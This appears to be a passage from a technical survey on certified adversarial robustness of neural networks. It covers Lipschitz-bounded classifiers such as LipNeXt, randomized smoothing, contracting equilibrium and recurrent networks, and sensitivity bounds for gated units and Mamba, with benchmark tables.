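Hashemi and colleagues instead tighten the bound by restricting it to a region around the input. They compute the range of each neuron's input over that region. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope 1, one whose input stays negative has slope 0, and only those whose input can take either sign keep the whole interval [0, 1]. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) within 0.5 of x = 1, the second neuron is always off and the local bound is 1. A local bound holds only inside its region, so the certified radius is the smaller of the margin formula's value and the distance to the region's edge.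 Each input needs its own calculation.

Tightening these bounds would not help the ResNet-56 much. Its decision changes at a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate can extend beyond that. Larger certified radii require training a different network.

### Fixing L = 1 by design

Most certified networks give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants is also at most 1. The main building block is the orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW = I. It preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². Because it stretches all directions equally, the layers have no directions of greatest stretch that could fail to line up, and the product bound becomes nearly exact.

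In incremental stability terms, such a network has C = 1 and ρ = 1. Differences never grow from layer to layer, and the orthogonal layers don't shrink them. Contraction would not help here, because it would shrink the differences between classes as well as those the perturbation causes.

Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where they impose the constraint. The oldest approach puts it in the loss, as in Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks (2017), which add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖². With a suitable step size, each step of gradient descent on this penalty alone replaces each singular value σ by σ(1 + (1 − σ²)/2), so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. Only a few such steps are practical per training update, and the classification loss also moves the weights in other directions. The resulting network has L close to 1 but no strict bound.

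Parameterization computes W from unconstrained numbers θ by a formula that always returns a suitable matrix. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a, so W remains a rotation however a changes during training. SOC layers extend this to convolutions by approximating the exponential with a truncated series. The Cayley and LOT constructions take a Fourier transform of the convolution and apply other formulas at each frequency. BRONet builds its matrices from reflections. AOL layers rescale the weights so that they cannot lengthen any vector, and CPL and SLL layers constrain a whole residual block, including the activation. All of these methods must evaluate their formula and differentiate through it at every training step.

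The third approach changes the optimiser. It starts from an orthogonal W, discards the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, and multiplies W by a small rotation instead of adding an update. W stays orthogonal throughout, apart from numerical error.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant L inflates the certified radius. The power method, a standard way to compute spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked GloRo, a widely used certifier, and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST digit test set as robust to perturbations of length up to 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than this figure allows. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping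 it early does not underestimate L.

Once L is fixed, only a larger margin M can increase the certified radius, so a network trained without regard to margins may have valid certificates with radii close to zero. The simplest remedy is a hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), which is positive until the margin is large enough to certify radius ε. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The true class scores higher than the artificial one exactly when the certified radius reaches ε. BRONet's loss gives less weight to examples already well beyond the target, so that training can focus on the others.

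### LipNeXt and the networks before it

The largest network of this kind is LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. LipNeXt is also the most recent image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial.

LipNeXt's optimiser keeps its matrices orthogonal. The rotation at each step is a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of compute, but large models train with small steps, for which a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. When the step matrix A has norm below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2, with an error of at most about 0.00002. For larger steps they add further terms. Once per epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one so errors don't accumulate.

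An image network also needs to pass information between neighbouring positions, which convolutions normally do. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each of the four directions, between multiplications by orthogonal matrices. Without any shift, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels gives 79.0%, possibly because information about position is then lost. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

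The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues' comparison, in per cent. "Generated" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21M | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | 27M | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT-20 | 18M | no | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
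| CPL XL | 236M | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Large | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236M | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
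| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, AOL and SLL still lead at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is about twelve to thirteen points lower than the larger LipNeXt's. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the small one at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset, and generated images reverse them. The images also help more than the change in architecture does. At 36/255, they add 7.7 points to BRONet, while switching from BRONet to the 256M LipNeXt adds 2.6 points without them and 0.9 with them.

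Lipschitz certification has always been weakest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger images. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified robust accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83M | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
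| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The last two columns come from separately trained networks, so no single LipNeXt has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. At that radius, LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8.2 points. At radius 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has about one twenty-third as many parameters.

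Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, which makes models of this size practical to train. Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.37, which would make the computed radii too large by the same factor.

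### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the main competitor to Lipschitz networks, works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results against Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

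The two methods are closely related. Let p(x) be the probability that the noisy classifier returns a given class, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. However erratic the underlying classifier is, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, because nearby inputs with noise added produce heavily overlapping distributions. The class keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. The certified radius is therefore

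r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when the top class has probability p = 0.9 under noise, and 1.16 when p = 0.99. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise.

Because p cannot be computed exactly, the certificate uses a lower confidence bound estimated from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 samples per input and allows a failure probability of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/10,000), about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. This explains why certified accuracy at that noise level is exactly zero at radius 2 in the paper's ImageNet results.

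| ImageNet, certified % at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise chosen per input | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The first two rows use a method by Carlini and colleagues, in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise before classification. The last row uses Sun and colleagues' method, which picks σ for each input and uses a second round of smoothing to certify that the choice wouldn't change for nearby inputs. It has good accuracy at small radii and still certifies some inputs at radius 2, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better at every radius up to 1.5.

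At radius 1, smoothing certifies 52.4%, more than double LipNeXt's 22.4%. The gap narrows at smaller radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% for smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2% at about the same radius (36/255). On CIFAR-10 the methods are close. In Sun and colleagues' tests, smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5 and has 86.6% accuracy at radius zero. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, with 92.7% clean accuracy.

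Smoothing leads Lipschitz networks but needs far more computation than the single run a Lipschitz network needs per input. It usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, and useful radii generally require a classifier trained on noisy images. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 GPU-seconds per image.

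The speed advantage of Lipschitz bounds over randomized smoothing is even greater when a network makes many decisions at once. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius. To change the classes of several pixels, a perturbation has to alter a separate set of scores for each one, and the squares of those pixels' radii must add up to no more than the square of the perturbation's length. A perturbation of length 0.5 can therefore change the classes of at most 25 pixels of radius 0.1, even if the image contains thousands of them. Certifying a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates.

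Several groups have tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to replace both the diffusion model and the classifier. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is on average 5.3% higher than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, and it uses 85 times less computation, but it still needs thousands of noisy samples. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. This reduces computation by a factor of nearly ten, and by up to 494 on small devices, but the calculated radius is only as accurate as the linear approximation.

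Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee instead. They tune a test on a set of representative inputs so that, averaged over future inputs, it accepts at most 5% whose decision a perturbation has flipped. The certification step then takes one run instead of 1,950, and the test accepts 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for smoothing. A user learns how often the test fails but has no guarantee for any particular input.

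Hu and colleagues object that even ordinary smoothing, with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, is unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The second objection is weaker when the votes are nearly unanimous. If all 10,000 samples agree and σ = 0.5, reducing the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% shrinks the certified radius only from 1.60 to 1.50. LipNeXt's guarantee isn't absolute in practice either, because its certificates depend on rounding errors that nobody has bounded.

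### Does a Lipschitz limit cost accuracy?

LipNeXt's 57% on ImageNet is far below the 85% or more that unconstrained classifiers reach, and Lipschitz networks have long been considered inaccurate. This might suggest that limiting a classifier's sensitivity restricts what it can do.

Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that constraining a network's Lipschitz constant L does not, at least in principle, limit which decisions it can make. Dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 that makes exactly the same decisions. For two classes, an even better score is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by some length changes this distance by no more than that length, so the score has L = 1. It reproduces every decision of the original classifier and certifies each input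 out to the true boundary, which is the largest radius that any method could prove.

Requiring a certified radius can reduce accuracy. If two inputs get different decisions, their certified regions cannot overlap, so two images 0.2 apart can't both have a radius above 0.1. When images from different classes lie that close together, some correct decisions can't be certified at a radius above 0.1.

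On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. The architecture is the same and L is 1 in both cases, so the 16-point drop comes from training for larger margins. The comparison between AOL and LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 shows a similar trade-off.

Brau and colleagues review which architectures can represent the ideal function. Stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value without losing gradient norm, which helps explain why LipNeXt and others use different activations. Networks that sort their activations in groups can approximate any Lipschitz function, and so can residual ReLU networks with L = 1. However, the proofs cover only functions with a single output, not multi-class classifiers, which have many outputs.

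If much of the remaining gap comes from too little capacity and data, larger models and datasets should narrow it, and so far they have. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the parameters twice by widening the network. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, so a gain of 20 points would take roughly sixteen times as many images. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

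## Building recurrent and equilibrium networks that contract

A certified classifier only has to keep differences from growing over a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network may run for millions of steps, and small input differences can add up without limit, as in the scalar system with ρ = 1, so differences have to decay for a guarantee to hold at any length.

The firing-rate network, which neuroscientists also use as a model of connected neurons, is the simplest place to see how one proves this:

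ẋ = −x + s(Wx + u)

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, W holds the weights between neurons, u is the input, and the activation function s acts on each neuron separately. The proofs assume only that the slope of s stays between 0 and 1, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

### What a norm of 0.8 guarantees

Let d be the difference between two trajectories with the same input. Their activations differ by DWd, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1, so

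ḋ = −d + DWd

The first term shrinks the length of d at rate 1. The second term can lengthen it at a rate of at most ‖W‖, because D never lengthens a vector. If ‖W‖ = 0.8, the length shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so at most e^(−0.2t) of the initial difference remains after time t. The difference takes at most about 3.5 units of time to halve.

With a constant input u, the network settles at the equilibrium x* = s(Wx* + u). If another input v leads to y*, then

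‖x* − y*‖ ≤ ‖W(x* − y*) + u − v‖ ≤ 0.8‖x* − y*‖ + ‖u − v‖

Subtracting 0.8‖x* − y*‖ from both sides leaves 0.2‖x* − y*‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖, so the equilibrium moves at most 5 times as far as the input. Neither this factor of 5 nor the convergence rate of 0.2 can be improved from the norm alone, because a single ReLU neuron with weight 0.8 attains both. It follows ẋ = −0.2x + u while it is active, and settles at 5u.

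### Matrix inequalities that allow larger weights

The norm doesn't depend on the sign of a weight. A single neuron with W = −10 has norm 10, but it inhibits itself, so differences decay at a rate between 1 and 11. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues derived conditions that account for sign in *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and extended the work in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026).

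They measure squared length as dᵀPd for a fixed positive definite matrix P. Let a = Wd be the difference between the neurons' inputs and b the difference between their outputs. As in LipSDP, the slope limits imply bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0 for every neuron. The network contracts at rate c if some P and some positive weights qᵢ satisfy

2dᵀP(b − d) + 2Σ qᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ −2c·dᵀPd  for all d and b

The first term is the rate of change of the squared length. The sum is never negative, so the inequality still holds when the sum is dropped. For W = −10, setting P = 10 and q = 1 makes the left side −20d² − 2b², which proves c = 1. For larger networks, a semidefinite program searches for P and q.

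If W is symmetric, the condition requires only that the largest eigenvalue of W, α, be below 1. The rate is 1 − α when α is positive and 1 when all eigenvalues are negative. The norm condition also requires every eigenvalue to be above −1. No weaker condition could work for symmetric weights, because with s(x) = x the network is linear and is stable only if α is below 1.

Asymmetric weights are harder to handle. Let W have rows (0, k) and (−k, 0), so that the second neuron excites the first and the first inhibits the second. The norm condition requires k < 1, while the matrix inequality allows any k below 2, with rate 1 − k/2. Gokhale and colleagues use k = 4 as a counterexample to a weaker test. The linear part W − I is then stable, with eigenvalues −1 ± 4i, but no single P satisfies the matrix inequality, and the network can in fact fail to contract. With ReLU activations, if the input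 alternates between keeping only the first neuron active and keeping only the second active, for one unit of time each, a small difference between two trajectories grows about 1.9-fold every two units.

An exact check in a given metric requires one matrix inequality for each combination of active and inactive neurons, or 2ⁿ inequalities for n neurons. The semidefinite program takes polynomial time but can fail to certify a network that contracts.

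The conditions are stricter for the discrete-time network x⁺ = s(Wx + u). With W = −10, one step can multiply a difference by −10. Gokhale and colleagues prove that any W passing their discrete-time test with factor ρ also passes the continuous-time one with rate (1 − ρ²)/2, but the converse is false. Simulating the continuous-time network therefore requires steps small enough to preserve contraction. The update x + h(−x + s(−10x + u)) multiplies differences by a factor between 1 − 11h and 1 − h. It contracts with h = 1/11, but with h = 1/2 it can enlarge a difference 4.5-fold.

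A loop of several parts can be stable without contracting as a whole. The "separation principle" in the second paper's title concerns a controller that acts on an estimate of a system's state. If the system would contract with the controller using the true state, and the estimator also contracts, the combined system converges exponentially to its equilibrium. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, as long as the estimator's model of the system is exact. If the model is slightly wrong, the remaining error is proportional to the mismatch.

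### Networks whose output is a fixed point

An equilibrium network, or implicit network, uses such an equilibrium as a layer. Given an input u, it solves

x = s(Ax + Bu)

for x and returns Cx + Du. Solving the equation by repeated substitution amounts to running an infinitely deep network with the same weights in every layer. Ordinary deep networks are a special case in which x lists the activations of all layers and A passes each layer's activations to the next.

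The equation may have no solution or several. For example, x = ReLU(2x + u) has no solution when u = 1 and two solutions, 0 and 1, when u = −1. Contraction guarantees exactly one solution.

In *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate. This can give a tighter bound on the effect of an attack that changes every pixel a little. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.55, so a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 would let the output move by up to 0.55. In the largest-difference norm, the same constant limits the output's movement to 0.01.

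Their condition for a unique solution is that in every row of A, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries come to less than 1. Let μ be the largest of these row sums. If no input coordinate changes by more than ε, no coordinate of x changes by more than

‖B‖·ε / (1 − max(μ, 0))

For example, let A have rows (−5, 0.5) and (0.5, −5), and let B be the identity. The norm of A is 5.5, which is too large for Banach's theorem, but μ is −4.5 and the bound is ε. Repeated substitution may diverge, so Jafarpour and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the old x and the new one at each step. If the new one has weight 1/6, each step leaves at most 5/6 of the previous error.

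During training, A is built from an unconstrained matrix T by subtracting each row's sum of absolute values from its diagonal entry and adding a chosen γ < 1. In row i of A, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries then equals tᵢᵢ − |tᵢᵢ| + γ, which never exceeds γ. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with the Lipschitz bound as a penalty in the loss were more resistant to some classes of adversarial perturbation. The networks were also more accurate than two earlier kinds of equilibrium network.

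Manchester and colleagues report results for a related design that limits the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. On MNIST, its error under adversarial perturbations of size 5 was about 15%, compared with 50–60% for the comparison networks. The limit also slightly lowered the error on unperturbed images, perhaps because it acted as a regulariser. These results show resistance to the attacks used, but certifying robustness for a given image would still require the margin formula.

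Gokhale and colleagues give a formula that produces exactly the weights that pass their continuous-time test. For a single neuron, it reduces to

w = 2√(1 − c)·σz − z²

with σ between −1 and 1 and z positive. This can never exceed 1 − c but can be as negative as one likes. With this formula they built an image classifier that reached 82.3% on CIFAR-10 with 134,000 parameters, while an earlier equilibrium network needed 854,000 for 82.0%. Both used data augmentation. In the new classifier, W and B themselves depend on the image. For any one image the layer has a unique equilibrium and converges to it, but its sensitivity to changes in the image is bounded only locally and has no single global constant.

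### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, combines a linear system with an equilibrium layer. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, define it by

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + b
wₜ = s(C₁xₜ + D₁₁wₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b′)

with an output that is linear in x, w and u. Setting D₁₁ = 0 gives an ordinary recurrent network. With other choices of weights, the same equations describe any deep feedforward network or any stable linear system.

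Keeping such a network stable during training is difficult because the set of stable matrices is not convex. For example, the matrices with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0.5) are both stable, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is therefore unstable. A training step from a stable matrix can easily end at an unstable one.

RENs avoid this with a direct parameterization, a formula that turns any list of numbers into the weights of a contracting network. The idea already works for a scalar system x⁺ = ax. Take any 2 × 2 matrix X and form H = XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity. H is positive definite, so its entries satisfy h₁₂² < h₁₁h₂₂. Now set

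a = −2h₁₂/(h₁₁ + h₂₂)

Since √(h₁₁h₂₂) is at most (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2, |a| is always below 1, so gradient descent can change X in any way without making the system unstable. For a full REN, H has more blocks, and one reads the weights and the metric from them in the same way.

A second version of the formula also enforces a chosen incremental gain γ, the Lipschitz constant from input sequence to output sequence. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023) provides software that lets the user set the contraction rate or the gain. The step that takes the most computation is a matrix inversion each time training updates the weights.

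Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on one wing vibrated the aircraft, and three accelerometers recorded its response. Each network had about 118,000 parameters and predicted the accelerations from the shaker's signal. The researchers then used gradient ascent to search for the input perturbation with the largest effect relative to its size. The table gives results for RENs with a triangular D₁₁, which are faster to run.

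| Prescribed gain limit | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Test error (%) | 30.0 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 16.2 |

Test error is the size of the prediction error relative to that of the signal. The true gain lies between the values in the first two rows, so the limits of 10, 20 and 40 are nearly tight. Reducing the gain found from 91.0 to 36.7 raised the error by about four points, but reducing it to 8.8 nearly doubled the error. In a separate comparison, a standard recurrent network and an LSTM (a widely used gated network) both amplified a small adversarial perturbation at least 290-fold, while two gain-limited RENs amplified it 37-fold and 8.6-fold. The REN without a gain limit was slightly more accurate than the LSTM, so contraction alone did not reduce accuracy on this task.

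### Gated units and neural differential equations

Gated networks decide at each step how much of their state to keep. A simplified gated unit has the update

h⁺ = zh + (1 − z)·tanh(wh + u)

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1. If z is fixed, the unit contracts with a factor of at most z + (1 − z)|w|, which is 0.95 for z = 0.9 and w = 0.5. With w = 2 and no input, however, it settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign of its starting state. Two runs that start on opposite sides of zero never converge, so no theorem can prove contraction for all weights of such a unit.

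In a real gated recurrent unit (GRU), z also depends on the state, and the conditions have to account for this. Humphries and Midgley (2026) note in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that the stability conditions of Bonassi and colleagues for GRUs contain the factor 1/(1 − z̄), where z̄ is an upper bound on the gate. When z̄ is 0.99, this factor is 100.

Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, found that GRUs became contracting when trained, without any constraint, to infer a robot's state from a stream of observations. A model with contraction built in outperformed the ordinary GRU and trained more stably. On this task recent observations largely determine the answer, so a network loses little by forgetting old ones. The result is weaker evidence about tasks such as language modelling, where a single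 early sentence can matter much later.

Their theory treats the recurrent network as a neural ODE, ż = κg(z, o), where o is the observation and κ > 0 sets the speed. If every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of g's Jacobian is at most −1, two trajectories with the same observations converge at least as fast as e^(−κt). For a unit with velocity κ(−αz + λ·tanh(z + o)), this condition holds whenever α − |λ| ≥ 1, which is easy to enforce in training.

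Raising κ speeds up convergence but can make the physical state harder to decode from the network's state. Suppose the observations and their first ℓ time derivatives determine the physical state. Andrieu and colleagues prove that, for large enough κ, the map from the network's state back to the physical state has a Lipschitz constant of at most a multiple of κ^ℓ. With ℓ = 2, doubling κ quadruples this bound, and the decoding network may have to be larger. A digital implementation also needs shorter time steps. For g = −z, a step of length δ multiplies the difference between two network states by 1 − δκ, so the simulation diverges if δκ is above 2.

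### Selective state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba process sequences with recurrences that are linear in the state. Mamba is "selective" because it computes the coefficients of its recurrence from the current input. The recurrence splits into many scalar cells, and if one solves the underlying differential equation exactly over each step, a cell has the update

hₜ = kₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − kₜ)cₜ,  kₜ = e^(−λΔₜ)

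The decay rate λ > 0 is a trained constant, while the timescale Δₜ and the target cₜ depend on the input. A large Δₜ overwrites the state with cₜ, and a small one leaves it almost unchanged.

When two runs of a cell receive the same inputs, their difference shrinks by the factor kₜ < 1 at each step. This holds for all trained weights, but there is no minimum rate of shrinkage because Δₜ can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one model that Humphries and Midgley trained, the lower bound they could establish on the timescale was about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to give a useful contraction bound in practice.

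Perturbing the input also changes Δₜ and cₜ. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues measures the change in Δₜ by subtraction and grows linearly with sequence length unless the timescale has a positive minimum. Humphries and Midgley measure it as a ratio instead. Suppose the two timescales differ by a factor of at most eʳ, the targets by at most η, and all states and targets of the perturbed run lie between −M and M. The key step is to show that kₜ then changes by at most (eʳ − 1)(1 − kₜ). When the cell barely updates, the change in kₜ is equally small. The difference dₜ between the two states therefore satisfies

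|dₜ| ≤ kₜ|dₜ₋₁| + (1 − kₜ)E,  E = η + 2M(eʳ − 1)

The right side is a weighted average of the previous difference and E, so two runs with the same start never differ by more than E, however long the sequence. If M = 1, η = 0 and the timescales differ by about 1%, E is 0.020. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose difference comes arbitrarily close to 0.010, so for small perturbations the bound is at most about twice the best possible.

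The bound for a whole Mamba block is much looser. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data and bounded how far each block's output could move for any input. After 5,000 steps, the older type of bound was about 540 times larger than theirs in one model and 20,000 times larger in the other. But their bounds were still 300,000 to 3 million times the largest effect that gradient attacks found. Most of the slack comes from assuming the worst possible input at every stage. When they computed the bound around one known input, for small enough perturbations, it was at most 12.7 times the attack's result.

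Mamba's released code uses an approximate input term, and with this approximation the bound also requires a maximum timescale. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3, whose state is complex-valued.

Whether a guarantee survives training depends on how the designer obtained it.

| Network | Guarantee | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate network, trained freely | Contraction | Norm below 1, or the matrix inequality |
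| Firing-rate network, from the formula of Gokhale and colleagues | Contraction at a chosen rate | Nothing further |
| Equilibrium network of Jafarpour and colleagues | Unique output and a Lipschitz bound | Nothing further, if built from T |
| REN | Contraction, and a gain limit if chosen | Nothing further |
| GRU | Contraction | Limits on gates and recurrent weights |
| Neural ODE | Contraction at rate κ | A limit on the Jacobian, imposed or checked |
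| Mamba cell, exact update | Bounded difference at every length | Nothing further, but the trained weights determine the bound's size |

### How long a contracting network remembers

If a network contracts with factor ρ and C = 1, at most a fraction ρⁿ of any difference remains after n steps. The number of steps until only a fraction ε can remain is

n = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/ρ)

In continuous time the denominator is the rate c. In the firing-rate network with rate 0.2, a difference shrinks to at most 1% of its initial size after 23 units of time. The last column of the next table gives the most that a steady input difference of 1 can add up to in the scalar system xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + uₜ.

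| ρ | Steps until 1% remains | Accumulated effect of a steady difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 10,000 |

Lengthening this system's memory tenfold also makes the system ten times as sensitive to a lasting disturbance. Multiplying the input by 1 − ρ avoids the extra sensitivity but makes each input's effect smaller. With ρ = 0.9999, each input enters with a weight of only 0.0001.

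In exact arithmetic, the faded information is still present, and a sensitive enough readout could recover it, but that readout would also amplify noise and rounding errors. If the network can't resolve a difference once it shrinks below 1/256 of its original size, a contraction factor of 0.9 erases the difference after 53 steps.

In some tasks, a model is meant to forget its starting state. Revay and colleagues trained a REN to reconstruct a simulated combustion process at 51 points from the known boundary conditions and one measurement in the middle. The REN started from a wrong guess and quickly converged to the true state. A second copy of the simulation, started from the same wrong guess but without the measurement, did not. The contracting network could forget its starting state because the measurements kept supplying the information it needed.

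When an early input matters later and is not repeated, the designer has to relax uniform contraction. The mildest option is to mix fast and slow parts. In one of Humphries and Midgley's models, the timescales lie between 0.001 and 0.1 and the trained decay rates between 0.912 and 17.14. The slowest cell can therefore take about 5,050 steps to shrink a difference by 99%, while the fastest can take only 3. RENs can also have a contraction factor slightly above 1, which lets differences grow slowly and may be acceptable in a run of known length.

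A selective model can change its rate from one input to the next. If a cell overwrites 90% of its state at an important token and then uses λΔₜ = 0.00001 for 10,000 steps, about 90% of what it stored is still there. A cell with a fixed rate could hold a value that well only with ρ = 0.99999, and each new input would then have a weight of 0.00001. Because a selective model's rate can change, a perturbation that turns one of the holding steps into an overwriting step can erase the memory. The bound of Humphries and Midgley gives no useful protection against this, because once a perturbation can double a timescale, E is no smaller than the limit that follows from both states being bounded.

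The gated unit with w = 2 is not globally contracting. It can hold one bit indefinitely by staying near 0.96 or −0.96, and small disturbances around either value still die out. A larger disturbance can flip the bit, and the disturbed and undisturbed runs then stay apart.

Finally, a network can remember its inputs perfectly for a fixed time and still contract. RENs include delay lines, in which the state stores the last N inputs in N slots and moves each one along by a slot per step. A difference in one input keeps its full size until it leaves the last slot, then disappears. Measured in ordinary distance, the exponential bound therefore holds only with a large constant C. For N = 50 and ρ = 0.9, C has to be at least about 170, since the difference is still at full size 49 steps after it enters. The state must also grow in proportion to the number of inputs it remembers. Transformers have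 a similar limitation because they keep every token of their context available.

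## Bounding the sensitivity of transformers

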